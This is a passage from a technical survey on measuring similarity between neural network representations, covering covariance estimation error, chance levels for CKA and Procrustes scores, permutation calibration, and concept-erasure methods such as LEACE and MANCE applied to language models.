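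Many of the networks trained with labels or captions also matched at chance when the researchers kept the plan with the lowest distance, but for most of these networks, one of the 500 plans matched about 10% of the objects correctly. The researchers could identify that plan only because they knew the right answers. Two systems might therefore fail to match even if they represent the items similarly, because the search may have selected the wrong plan. This explanation is less convincing for the networks trained on images alone, since none of their plans matched more than 1.5% of the objects.

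### Matching distributions does not match individual examples

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment that a map between networks can achieve. Instance-level alignment means that the map sends each input's activation in one network to the same input's activation in the other. Distributional alignment means only that the mapped activations have the same distribution as the target activations. Instance-level alignment implies distributional alignment, but not the reverse. For example, flipping the sign of the first coordinate in network A maps a cloud of activations centred on the origin onto itself, but sends almost every activation to the wrong place.

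For linear maps and centred Gaussian clouds, it is easy to describe all the maps that match the distribution. If the covariances are C_A and C_B, the map M has to satisfy MC_AMᵀ = C_B, and the solutions are

M = C_B^(1/2) Q C_A^(−1/2), for any rotation or reflection Q.

At width 768, Q has 294,528 free parameters, and the distributions provide no basis for choosing one Q over another. Non-Gaussian distributions could in principle narrow the choice.

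Dhimoila and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with three vision models and 1.2 million images. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and translated activations by encoding them with one model's autoencoder and decoding them with another's. They trained some versions on pairs of activations from the same image in two models, and others only to match distributions, using an MMD computed on many one-dimensional projections. They chose this over a Wasserstein distance, which takes a lot of computation and behaves poorly in high dimensions.

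They measured the R² of the translated activations and a concept-consistency score. The score is high if classifiers and interventions built on one model's dictionary entries also work with the same-numbered entries in another model.

| Training signal | Translation R² | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Matching distributions, no pairs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pairs for all images | 0.47 | 0.62 |
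| Matching distributions, pairs for 1 image in 100 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Matching distributions, pairs for 1 image in 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Without pairs, matching distributions did not recover which activations belonged together. With pairs for 1% of the images, it did about as well as full pairing on translation and better on concept consistency. That 1% is still 12,000 images, far more than most concept datasets contain. Much of the performance also came from the pairs, because training on them without matching distributions already gave high scores.

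The failure without pairs was not quite complete. In a version that matched only the distributions of translated activations, classifiers transferred between models identified the object in 30% of images, compared with 54% for the version trained on pairs. With 1,000 possible classes, 30% is far above chance, so some coarse correspondence must have remained even though R² was zero.

A simulation with known factors gave the same main result. Two artificial networks shared 8 of their 32 factors. Training on pairs placed 97.5% of the shared factors at the same dictionary position in both networks, compared with 5% for matching distributions. The simulation was a hard case for matching distributions because every factor had the same distribution of values, so the distributions could not distinguish one factor from another. Real concepts differ in how often and how strongly they occur.

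Another common substitute for pairs is cycle consistency, which trains the maps so that sending an activation to the other network and back returns the original. It did no better, with a concept-consistency score of zero. Any invertible map satisfies cycle consistency if the return map is its inverse, even if it matches the wrong items.

Other methods have succeeded without pairs, so Dhimoila and colleagues' result doesn't mean that unpaired matching is impossible in general. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate text embeddings from one model's space to another's without paired data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews earlier unpaired methods, including one that aligned word vectors from languages as different as English and Finnish. Methods that link speech to text did worse than a fully supervised baseline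 but were still robust. Success probably depends on how distinctive the shape of the data is and on what the map must preserve besides the overall distribution.

A researcher who can run both language models can easily get paired activations by putting the same text through each. Unpaired methods are more useful when one of the models is unavailable. However, the Bures distance compares distributions, not individual statements. Even with a well-fitted rotation, a distance of zero means only that the two clouds have the same spread in the same directions. The statements at one end of the cloud in the first network could still be at the opposite end in the second.

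## Sampling error and chance levels

The formulas in the previous sections use each network's true mean and covariance. In practice, researchers estimate these from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Depending on the method, the resulting errors can make identical distributions look different or unrelated networks look alike.

### Why covariance is harder to estimate than a mean

In d dimensions, a mean has d entries and a covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 1,275 when d = 50. Suppose a researcher draws n = 100 examples from a 50-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared error of the estimated mean averages 0.5, which is 1% of the total variance. The squared error of the estimated covariance, summed over all entries, averages (d² + d)/(n − 1) ≈ 26, which is about half the sum of the true matrix's squared entries (50).

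Although every true variance is 1, the estimated variances along the principal axes range from roughly (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², or 0.09 to 2.9 in this example. The researcher would see a long, flat cloud instead of a sphere. Inverting the matrix makes the error worse, because the direction with the smallest estimated variance gets a weight of about 12 instead of 1.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance estimate also has no inverse, which rules out whitening, the Fisher discriminant and the KL divergence. With 500 examples at width 4,096, at least 3,597 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. A researcher can still compute the Bures distance, but two samples from the same distribution will lie in different subspaces and appear far apart.

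### Two samples from the same distribution

Now suppose the researcher draws two samples of 100 from that 50-dimensional Gaussian and measures the KL divergence between them. The true value is zero. Adding the divergences in both directions cancels the determinants and leaves

½[tr(Σ̂₂⁻¹Σ̂₁) + tr(Σ̂₁⁻¹Σ̂₂)] − d + ½δᵀ(Σ̂₁⁻¹ + Σ̂₂⁻¹)δ,

where the hats mark estimates and δ is the difference between the two sample means. The last term comes from the means and the rest from the covariances.

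On average, the inverse of an estimated covariance is too large by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) = 99/48 ≈ 2.06. Each trace therefore averages 103 instead of 50, and the covariance term averages 53 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Each coordinate of δ has a variance of 2/100, so the mean term averages 50 × 0.02 × 2.06 ≈ 2.1 nats. The true distributions are identical, so all of this divergence is sampling error, and about 96% of it comes from the covariance term.

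The false difference, 53 nats, is also large. Two clouds with the same known covariance would need centres 7.3 standard deviations apart to produce it. The real difference between networks A and C, summed over both directions, is only 14 nats for each label.

| Examples per sample | Covariance term | Mean term | Share from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 319 | 12.3 | 96% |
| 100 | 53 | 2.1 | 96% |
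| 200 | 17 | 0.67 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 96% |

More data shrinks both terms but hardly changes their ratio, which is close to (d + 1)/2. So even with many examples, finding that most of the difference between two clouds lies in their covariances is not evidence of a real difference. That requires a total difference larger than sampling error would produce.

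The Gaussian Wasserstein distance has the same problem in a milder form. For two samples of 100, the squared Bures distance averages about 13 and the squared distance between the means averages 1.

### Remedies and what they distort

The three common remedies all change the shape of the cloud. The simplest is to project the activations onto k principal components, which leaves only k(k + 1)/2 numbers to estimate. But the projection discards low-variance directions, where a concept may be easiest to read. In network A, keeping only the first axis lowers the best possible AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76.

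Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage replaces the estimate with a weighted average of itself and a sphere that has the same total variance:

(1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρ(tr Σ̂/d)I.

The method sets ρ from the data to minimise the expected squared error, so smaller samples usually get more shrinkage. The resulting covariance estimate has an inverse whenever ρ is above zero. But shrinkage also makes every estimated cloud of activations rounder, so two networks can look more alike just because there was less data.

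Ridge regularisation adds a constant λ to every variance. This gives the same direction as shrinkage with ρ = λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the average variance per dimension, because the two matrices differ only in scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that the estimated covariance and the spherical covariance have equal weight at λ = τ. The best probes in that experiment used λ between one and three times τ, so their covariance was half to three-quarters spherical. Scale does matter when measuring a distance, because ridge increases the total variance while shrinkage preserves it.

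Networks A and C show how much these choices can matter even with unlimited data.

| Treatment | Variances in A | Variances in C | Squared Bures distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0.25 | 0.25, 4 | 4.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 5, 1.25 | 1.25, 5 | 2.5 |
| Shrinkage, ρ = 0.5 | 3.06, 1.19 | 1.19, 3.06 | 0.87 |
| Each network's own largest component | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row the covariance difference disappears completely, because the researcher has kept a different axis in each network.

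Some methods combine all three remedies. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits Gaussians to the activations that vision-language models produce for faithful and hallucinated image descriptions. Even with 5,000 pairs of descriptions, it projects the activations onto a small number of directions, shrinks both covariances and adds a small constant. The chosen directions are prominent in the hallucinated activations and lie outside the main directions of the faithful ones. This suits the paper's aim of correcting the difference, but a distance measured along these directions could overstate how much the full distributions differ.

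### Estimating distances from limited samples

The Wasserstein distance is much harder to estimate directly from the examples than with the Gaussian formula. Duong and colleagues point out that in d dimensions, the error of the direct estimate shrinks only in proportion to s^(−1/d), where s is the number of examples. If activations filled 50 dimensions, halving the error would take 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many examples. This is why Duong and colleagues assume Gaussian clouds when they use the Wasserstein distance. The energy distance does not require this assumption, and its estimate converges much faster.

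Shape distances add a fitted rotation, which can overfit the sample. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) studied the ordinary estimate, which fits the best rotation to the sample and then measures the remaining distance. The corresponding similarity score is the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance C_BA, divided by √(tr C_A · tr C_B). It is 1 for networks that differ only by a rotation and overall scale, and 0 for networks with no linear relationship.

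For two unrelated networks with equal variance in every direction, their result implies a score of about

(8/3π)√(d/n) ≈ 0.85√(d/n)

when the number of inputs n is much larger than d. With 50 dimensions, 500 inputs give a false similarity of about 0.27 and 5,000 give 0.085. At width 4,096, reaching 0.085 would take about 410,000 inputs. Doubling the width therefore requires twice as many inputs in this example, and the proven upper bound allows for cases that require four times as many.

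The inflation is worst when the true similarity is low. Pospisil and colleagues compared 100 units from each of two trained image classifiers, using 432,064 images to establish the true score. With small samples, the ordinary estimate was up to three times too high. The error also varied with how many directions the activations effectively filled (a correlation of −0.31), so two pairs of networks could get different scores only because one pair's variance was more concentrated.

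Pospisil and colleagues also propose an estimator that lets the researcher set a limit on the bias by accepting more random error. On recordings from mouse visual cortex, it correctly gave a similarity near zero for unrelated responses, where the ordinary estimate was too high. But for two groups of 40 neurons and about 2,800 images, it was so imprecise that they could conclude only that the true similarity was probably between 0.25 and 0.75.

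*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove their bias entirely. The squared distance between the two centred tables of dot products does have an unbiased estimator, which leaves out comparisons of an input or a unit with itself. The estimator's variance shrinks as more inputs and units are sampled, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when one network's activations are uniformly larger, so comparing language models would first require deciding how to handle scale.

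### Agreement created by the alignment

A rotation fitted to a single pair of directions always gives a cosine of 1, because some rotation takes any direction to any other. Fitting one rotation to several concepts at once can still give cosines close to 1. For example, ten unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another in both networks, so one rotation can match all ten almost perfectly.

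Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in four language models. They gave each model 60 scenarios for each of two value axes (obedient versus emancipative, and sacred versus secular). Each scenario had two acceptable options. They calculated the direction for an axis as the difference between the model's mean activations for the two choices.

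Three of the models have a width of 4,096, so Didenko and colleagues compared their raw directions. Five of the six cosines were between −0.021 and 0.025, and the sixth was 0.296. The fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, has a width of 3,584. To compare it with the others, the researchers reduced the activations to 59 principal components and fitted a Procrustes rotation. The six cosines then had absolute values between 0.43 and 0.78, and one was negative.

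Neither set of cosines shows whether the models share value directions. Separate coordinate systems would produce raw cosines near zero anyway. Qwen3-8B and T-lite had cosines of 0.009 and 0.006, yet their average CKA on these scenarios was 0.73. The only raw cosine well above chance was between two models fine-tuned by Russian companies, and Didenko and colleagues could not rule out that a shared base model caused it.

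They also warn that the reduction and rotation can create alignment when there are so few examples. Sixty activations span at most 59 dimensions after centring, so the reduction discards nothing and the rotation can act on every dimension the data span. In the extreme case where all 60 activations are about equally far apart in both models, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space would be, one rotation can map each scenario's activation in one model to its activation in the other. The cosine between the two value directions is then the correlation between the models' choices, whatever their activations represent.

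### When untrained networks score higher

CKA can also be high for unrelated networks, because each input's match with itself inflates the score, especially in wide networks. If two unrelated networks have width d and equal variance in every direction, their CKA on n inputs is approximately

d/(n + d).

At width 4,096, the chance level is 0.89 for 500 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. Uneven variance lowers it because the effective dimension d_eff replaces d. With 500 inputs and a d_eff of 40, the chance level is 0.07. Two pairs of networks can therefore have very different chance levels even at the same width.

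*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces high CKA scores for random representations to this bias and finds that debiasing CKA largely removes them. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* confirms that debiased CKA stays near zero on real networks when the input pairing is shuffled. It was at most 0.00054 on 25,000 samples.

This bias may explain a strange result in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026). The study compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised versions of both. One measure was mutual nearest neighbours, the share of each input's closest neighbours that are the same in both networks.

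| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training appears to have destroyed almost all of the similarity as measured by CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates, which dominate these measures more in trained networks than in untrained ones. That probably explains the low scores for trained networks, but the high scores for untrained networks could arise without any shared structure. The test used 24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 inputs, while the networks have widths of 896 and 768. At these sizes, the formula above predicts a CKA above 0.9 for unrelated networks with evenly spread activations.

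Memory limits restricted this check to one pair of models, but it shows that a researcher cannot assume an untrained network will score near zero. Untrained networks are a useful control for similarity that comes from the architecture or the inputs, such as two sentences sharing most of their words. This control works best when trained and untrained networks receive the same inputs and the score is debiased. Otherwise, the difference between them may only reflect how evenly each network spreads its variance.

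### Finding the chance level by shuffling

A more direct way to find the chance level is to break the relationship of interest and repeat the whole analysis. To test a concept's direction, a researcher can shuffle the labels, recompute Δμ in each network, apply the same map and record the cosine, repeating these steps several hundred times.

The cosines from shuffled labels measure different things depending on whether both networks get the same shuffle. If the researcher shuffles the labels separately for each network, the cosines measure how closely unrelated directions match by chance, including the effect of anisotropy. If both networks get the same shuffle, the cosines measure how well the map carries an arbitrary division of the same texts. When B is an exact rotation of A, every such division gives a cosine of 1. A cosine of 1 for truthfulness is then good evidence that the networks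 match in general, but not that they match better on truthfulness than on any other division of the texts.

When two clouds are in the same coordinates, the researcher can pool their activations and split them again at random. In the example with two samples of 100, the random splits would also give about 55 nats, so the original 55 would be about what chance produces.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns shuffling into a correction for any similarity score. The researcher keeps one network's activations in order, shuffles the other's so that they no longer belong to the same inputs, and recomputes the score, 200 times in the paper's experiments. The threshold τ is the score at the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and the real one together. The calibrated score is

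max(0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ)),

where s is the real score and s_max the highest possible one. A CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05.

The score of the best-matching pair of layers needs its own correction, because the highest of a thousand chance scores is higher than a typical one. Correcting each pair separately does not remove this inflation. The paper applies each shuffle to all of the second network's layers, repeats the search and records the highest score.

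These corrections weakened some of the evidence that vision and language models converge. Across 204 pairs of models compared on 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For the Procrustes measure it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance levels could differ greatly between models.

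Shuffling is valid only if the examples are interchangeable. If a dataset contains matched pairs, or twenty statements about each city, the researcher has to shuffle within pairs or move whole groups together. Shuffling pairings also tests just whether the networks have anything in common, so two networks that both encode only sentence length would pass. To test for agreement beyond the label, a researcher can shuffle pairings only among examples with the same label, which preserves the difference between the labels.

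Xiong and colleagues object that this kind of correction sets a zero point but does not remove the bias in the estimate. They still recommend permutation for testing whether a distance is zero, because the usual alternative, resampling the data with replacement to get error bars, is unreliable for that test.

### Held-out concepts and split halves

To test whether a map works for concepts that were not used to fit it, a researcher can fit the rotation on some concepts and compute cosines only for others, as Shang and colleagues did. Shuffling does not test this. The held-out concepts should not be closely related to the fitted ones.

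A researcher also needs to know how high a score could be if the networks agreed perfectly. To estimate this, the researcher can split the examples in half and compare the directions computed from each half within each network. If the two directions have a cosine of r_A in one network and r_B in the other, and the sampling errors in the two networks are independent, perfect agreement would give a cosine of about √(r_A r_B). The errors are not independent when both networks process the same texts, because an unusual sentence can push both estimates the same way. The observed cosine can then exceed this limit.

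The halves must not overlap, because shared pairs inflate the cosine between their mean differences. Braun measured how quickly mean differences stabilize in Llama 2 7B Chat as the sample grows, comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. But the small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so their vectors shared some sampling error with the 500-pair vector. If the pairs are independent, a cosine of exactly 0.9 between a 100-pair vector and the 500-pair vector implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100.

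Comparing covariances requires the same check and a larger sample. If the Bures distance between two halves of one network's examples is as large as the distance between the two networks, the comparison has not detected a difference. Both distances must be computed from samples of the same size. Halves of 100 examples have about twice the squared sampling error of full sets of 200, so using halves for the distance within one network and full sets for the distance between networks could hide a real difference.

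## What covariance reveals about a concept that its mean does not

Comparing covariances requires more data than comparing means. Whether it is worth doing depends partly on whether the spread of activations within a single network contains information about a concept beyond what the two class means contain.

### What equal means rule out

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that two labels have the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor wᵀh + b does better than the best constant prediction under any loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of its values at each. The cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimises is one example.

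One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. For a given label, the average loss over the activations is at least the loss at their mean, so replacing each activation with the mean for its label never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If the two means are equal, the predictor gives every example the same prediction after this replacement, so the original predictor can do no better than a constant one.

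For the other half, suppose that a share p of the examples have the concept, and start from the best constant prediction, which is p for every example. The gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to w is then

E[(p − z)h] = −p(1 − p)Δμ,

where z is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. If Δμ is not zero, moving w slightly towards Δμ lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best linear predictor after all.

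The theorem does not determine what a nonlinear reader could learn. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is Gaussian with mean 0 for both labels, but its variance is 1 without the concept and 9 with it. Using the coordinate's raw value as the score gives an AUROC of 0.5. Using its distance from zero gives 0.80, because large values in either direction are much more common with the concept. The two densities are equal at a distance of 1.57. Guessing "present" beyond that distance and "absent" within it is right for 60% of the examples with the concept and 88% of those without it, which is 74% overall if the labels are equally common.

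The same example shows why the theorem specifies convex losses. A linear classifier that predicts "present" only above 1.57 is right 62% of the time. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so equal means do not guarantee that every linear classifier will have chance accuracy.

### Erasing the mean difference

*LEACE* uses the theorem to remove a concept from a network's activations. The method, also called LEACE, finds the linear map plus offset that makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two labels it simplifies to

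h → h − Δμ · (Σ_W⁻¹Δμ)ᵀ(h − h̄) / (ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ),

where h̄ is the mean of all the activations. LEACE measures the concept along the Fisher discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and subtracts it along the mean difference. This is the same division of labour between filters and patterns that Haufe and colleagues described for brain recordings.

An older approach deletes the component of each activation along Δμ, which also makes the means equal but changes the activations more than LEACE does. In network A, when the labels are equally common, deletion moves activations by an average squared distance of 4.5, compared with 2.25 for LEACE. Deletion moves them more because A's activations vary widely along Δμ for reasons unrelated to the concept, and it removes that variation too.

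LEACE applies the same map to every activation regardless of its label, so it doesn't generally make the two covariances equal. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the means already match, so LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear probe trained after LEACE can therefore test whether a network's activations contain information about a concept beyond the means.

### Shared covariance and covariance differences

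If both labels have the same covariance, that covariance affects which direction best reads the concept but contains no information about the label by itself. In network A, taking the shared covariance into account raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.94. But if A's two means coincided, its two clouds would be identical and no method could tell them apart. If the covariances differ, the difference provides information about the label even when the means coincide.

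Both effects appear in the best possible score for two Gaussian clouds, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities:

½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½ ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁).

When Σ₀ = Σ₁, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving the Fisher discriminant plus a constant, but a quadratic term remains if the covariances differ. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the score is 4h²/9 − ln 3, which is zero at a distance of 1.57 from the origin.

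The within-class covariance Σ_W cannot show this kind of difference because it averages the covariances of the two labels. Variances of 1 and 9 pool to 5, and so do two variances of 5. The Fisher discriminant and the whitened cosine both use Σ_W, so they account for shared covariance but not for differences in covariance between the labels.

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended the theorem to polynomial predictors. A quadratic predictor can use squares and products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. A constant predictor does as well as any quadratic one if and only if the activations for each label have the same mean and covariance. For cubic predictors, the third moments must also be equal, and so on for higher degrees. Differences in covariance are therefore exactly the information that quadratic predictors can use and linear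 ones cannot.

### Do the labels of real concepts differ in spread?

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) looked for covariance differences between three pairs of text categories: computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus the theory of computation, and hateful versus non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. They ran 100 sentences from each category through the language models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence, and kept 50 principal components.

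They measured the difference between two covariance matrices by

F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₀‖),

where ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. F is 0 for identical matrices and about 1.41 for equally large clouds that spread in completely separate directions. To find the chance level, they shuffled the category labels 1,000 times and recomputed F.

| Pair | F in GPT-OSS-20B | F in BERT-large |
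|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 (p < 0.001) | 1.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 (p < 0.001) | 1.20 (p < 0.001) |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 0.42 (p = 0.025) | 0.49 (p = 0.130) |

The shuffling test has a flaw when the means differ, as they do for the two academic pairs. Each shuffled group mixes both topics, so the difference between their means adds the same large component to both groups' covariances and makes them look alike. The real F can then exceed the shuffled values even if the topics have the same covariance. Subtracting each topic's mean before shuffling would avoid this.

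The academic differences are still too large to be sampling error. With 100 examples per category in 50 dimensions, two samples from the same Gaussian would give an F of about 0.82 if the variance were equal in every direction, and less if it were uneven. The observed values are all about 1.2 or higher. The cause is less clear. Averages over longer sentences tend to vary less, so differences in sentence length or in how varied the sources are could change the spread.

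For the tweets, both measures are close to chance level. Identical Gaussian clouds with an effective dimension of about 10 would give an F of 0.45, in the middle of the observed range. The means hardly differed either, since tweets from different categories were only 1.2% further apart in cosine distance than tweets from the same category. Adding an instruction to classify each tweet as hateful or not did not make the difference clearer.

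Ponde and colleagues also split the KL divergence between the two groups of tweets into a mean term and a covariance term. The covariance term made up 93–94% of the total. They take this as confirmation that the means contribute almost nothing, but we would expect a similarly high share even if the groups did not differ at all. Two samples of this size from a single 50-dimensional Gaussian would give about 96%, as we calculated in the previous section.

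A similar problem affects their comparison of the academic pairs. When the topics were more closely related, the covariance share rose from 43% to 44% in one model and from 40% to 47% in the other. They suggest that the shape of the distribution becomes more important as the means converge. Sampling error alone could produce this pattern, because it keeps the covariance term well above zero even as the mean term shrinks.

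Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the location nor the shape of the activations reliably distinguishes hateful tweets. This fairly describes their measurements, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It used only the final layer and 100 tweets per category, and annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech.

### Removing covariance differences from language models

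A more direct test is to remove parts of the activations and check whether a nonlinear probe can still detect the concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) did this in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a short biography, and whether a response is safe. The other 80 used 40 facial attributes in an image model, each with two sets of other attributes that the erasure was meant to preserve.

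Their full method has three stages:

1. Apply LEACE to make the class means equal.
2. Compute the difference between the two labels' covariance matrices, find the two directions along which it is largest, and delete those directions from every activation.
3. Train a nonlinear probe to detect the concept, move each activation a small step in a direction that makes the concept harder to detect, and repeat for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds. Each step stays within the directions in which nearby natural activations vary.

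After each stage, they trained a new probe (a small neural network) on the edited activations. The table gives the probe's average accuracy across the 13 language models.

| Concept | Always guessing the more common label | After LEACE | After the covariance step | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
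| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

With the means equalised, the probe still did much better than guessing, so the activations contained information about all three concepts beyond what was in the means. Deleting two directions reduced the probe's average advantage over guessing from 18.6 to 8.9 percentage points. It removed almost all of the advantage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender.

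The experiment does not show that covariance differences account for half of the nonlinear information. Deleting a direction removes everything along it, including differences in skewness or clustering, but leaves all other covariance differences in place, so the ablation may overestimate or underestimate the contribution of covariance. It also had no control that deleted two other directions of similarly high variance.

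Small differences in variance along many directions can together carry more information about a concept than large differences along two. Suppose that activations with the concept have a variance of 1.2 in each of 100 independent directions, and those without it have a variance of 1. The size of the activation along any one direction has an AUROC of only 0.53, but the sum of squares over all 100 has an AUROC of about 0.82. Deleting two of the directions would hardly lower the combined AUROC. Avitan and colleagues argue that directions beyond the first two mostly reflect noise, and they report that deleting more did not reduce the probe's accuracy further. That result fits their explanation, but it would also occur if the remaining information were spread across many directions, with little in each.

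The probe was not fully reliable. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, the same as guessing, but 60.6% after the covariance step. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed information that was present. For sycophancy, accuracy after the covariance step exactly matched the share of the more common label in 12 of the 13 models, as it would if the probe gave every example that label. The deletion may have removed the information, or it may have made it harder for a probe to find within the limit of 200 training steps.

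The covariance step made less difference in the image model. Averaged over the 40 attributes, the probe beat guessing by 6.4 points after LEACE and by 5.1 after the covariance step. The step also mattered less when the third stage followed. In the language models, when damage to other concepts was limited to 5 points, the probe's remaining advantage was 0.7 points without the covariance step and 0.0 with it. When the limit was 1 point, the method met it in 33 of the 39 settings with the step and in 38 without it. These final figures slightly overstate the method's success, because for each setting Avitan and colleagues reported whichever round brought the probe closest to guessing on the test data.

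Together, the results are good evidence that a language model represents more about these concepts than their means capture, but weaker evidence about how much of that additional information is in differences in covariance.

### Making the covariances equal

Quirke and Belrose derived a more exact method that makes both the means and the covariances equal. It moves each label's distribution to a common target, chosen to keep the average squared change as small as possible. The optimal map from a cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ to a target with mean μ* and covariance Σ* is

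T(h) = μ* + A(h − μ), with A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ^(1/2)Σ*Σ^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ^(−1/2).

The matrix A stretches or squeezes the cloud until its covariance is Σ*. In the one-dimensional example, the values have a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 3 with it. If the two labels are equally common, the best target is a standard deviation of 2, so the method doubles the values without the concept and multiplies those with it by two-thirds. For Gaussian clouds, this removes all information about the label.

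For other distributions, the method can make the label easier to detect. It needs each example's label to choose the right map, and the map can add information about that label to the data. Pixel values, for example, always lie between 0 and 255. If each category of image is stretched differently, each ends up with its own range of possible values, and a flexible network can learn to recognise those ranges.

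Quirke and Belrose observed this when they trained new classifiers on edited image datasets. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more data to reach a low error. On one version of CIFAR-10, equalising the class means raised this area from 7.1 to 8.5 for a simple feedforward network, and equalising the covariances as well raised it to 11.4. For ConvNeXt V2, a more sophisticated image network, equalising the means changed the area only from 5.1 to 5.2, but equalising the covariances as well reduced it to 1.7, so the supposedly erased data was far easier to learn than the original.

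Quirke and Belrose also tried methods designed to avoid adding label information. One adjusted the images directly by gradient descent until the covariances almost matched, and gave a score of 10.0 for the feedforward network. This is well above the 8.5 for equal means, which supports the view that simple networks learn from covariance differences. Another method applied LEACE and then deleted the directions along which the categories' covariances differed most, much as MANCE does. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They suspected that deleting high-variance directions had made the data easier to learn from in other ways, but a follow-up test was ambiguous.

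These experiments show that a classifier's performance after covariance erasure is hard to interpret. Erasure can lower performance by removing information about the concept, but side effects of the edit can hide that drop or even turn it into a gain. The experiments used pixels rather than activations, so they do not show how language models represent concepts.

### Cosine and Wasserstein distance for judging reasoning steps

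A training experiment in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* offers indirect evidence that whole distributions are more useful than the directions of their means. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several solutions to a problem, and each token in a solution receives the same credit or blame. The experiment changed this method to give more weight to tokens where correct and incorrect solutions diverge. It measured divergence as the Wasserstein distance from each 100-token stretch of activations to the most similar stretch in solutions with the opposite outcome.

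The distance partly tracks the quality of the reasoning. The researchers cut solutions off at various points and had the model complete each partial solution 16 times. Where the success rate changed from one cut to the next, the distance tended to change in the opposite direction, with a rank correlation of −0.42. With Wasserstein weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the standard method.

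To test whether the choice of distance mattered, the researchers replaced the Wasserstein distance with three alternatives. Two of them, maximum mean discrepancy and a distance based on nearest points, also beat the standard method, though by slightly less than the Wasserstein distance did. The third, the cosine distance between the stretches' average activations, reached a best accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 48.8% for the standard method in that comparison. The paper concludes that the directions of the means are a poor guide to reasoning quality and that using them harms learning.

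The evidence for harm is weak, because the gap is about half a percentage point and the standard method's average had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across random seeds. The comparison also changes two things at once, since cosine distance ignores both the spread of the activations and the lengths of the means. The Wasserstein distance reflects both, and it is always at least as large as the Euclidean distance between the means. The experiment did not include that Euclidean distance as a separate measure, which a fair test of whether spread matters would do.

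### When adding the mean difference is optimal

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, discuss when steering by the mean difference is the optimal way to turn one distribution into the other. If the concept-absent and concept-present clouds are Gaussian, the optimal map is the one given above, with μ₀ and Σ₀ as the starting point and μ₁ and Σ₁ as the target:

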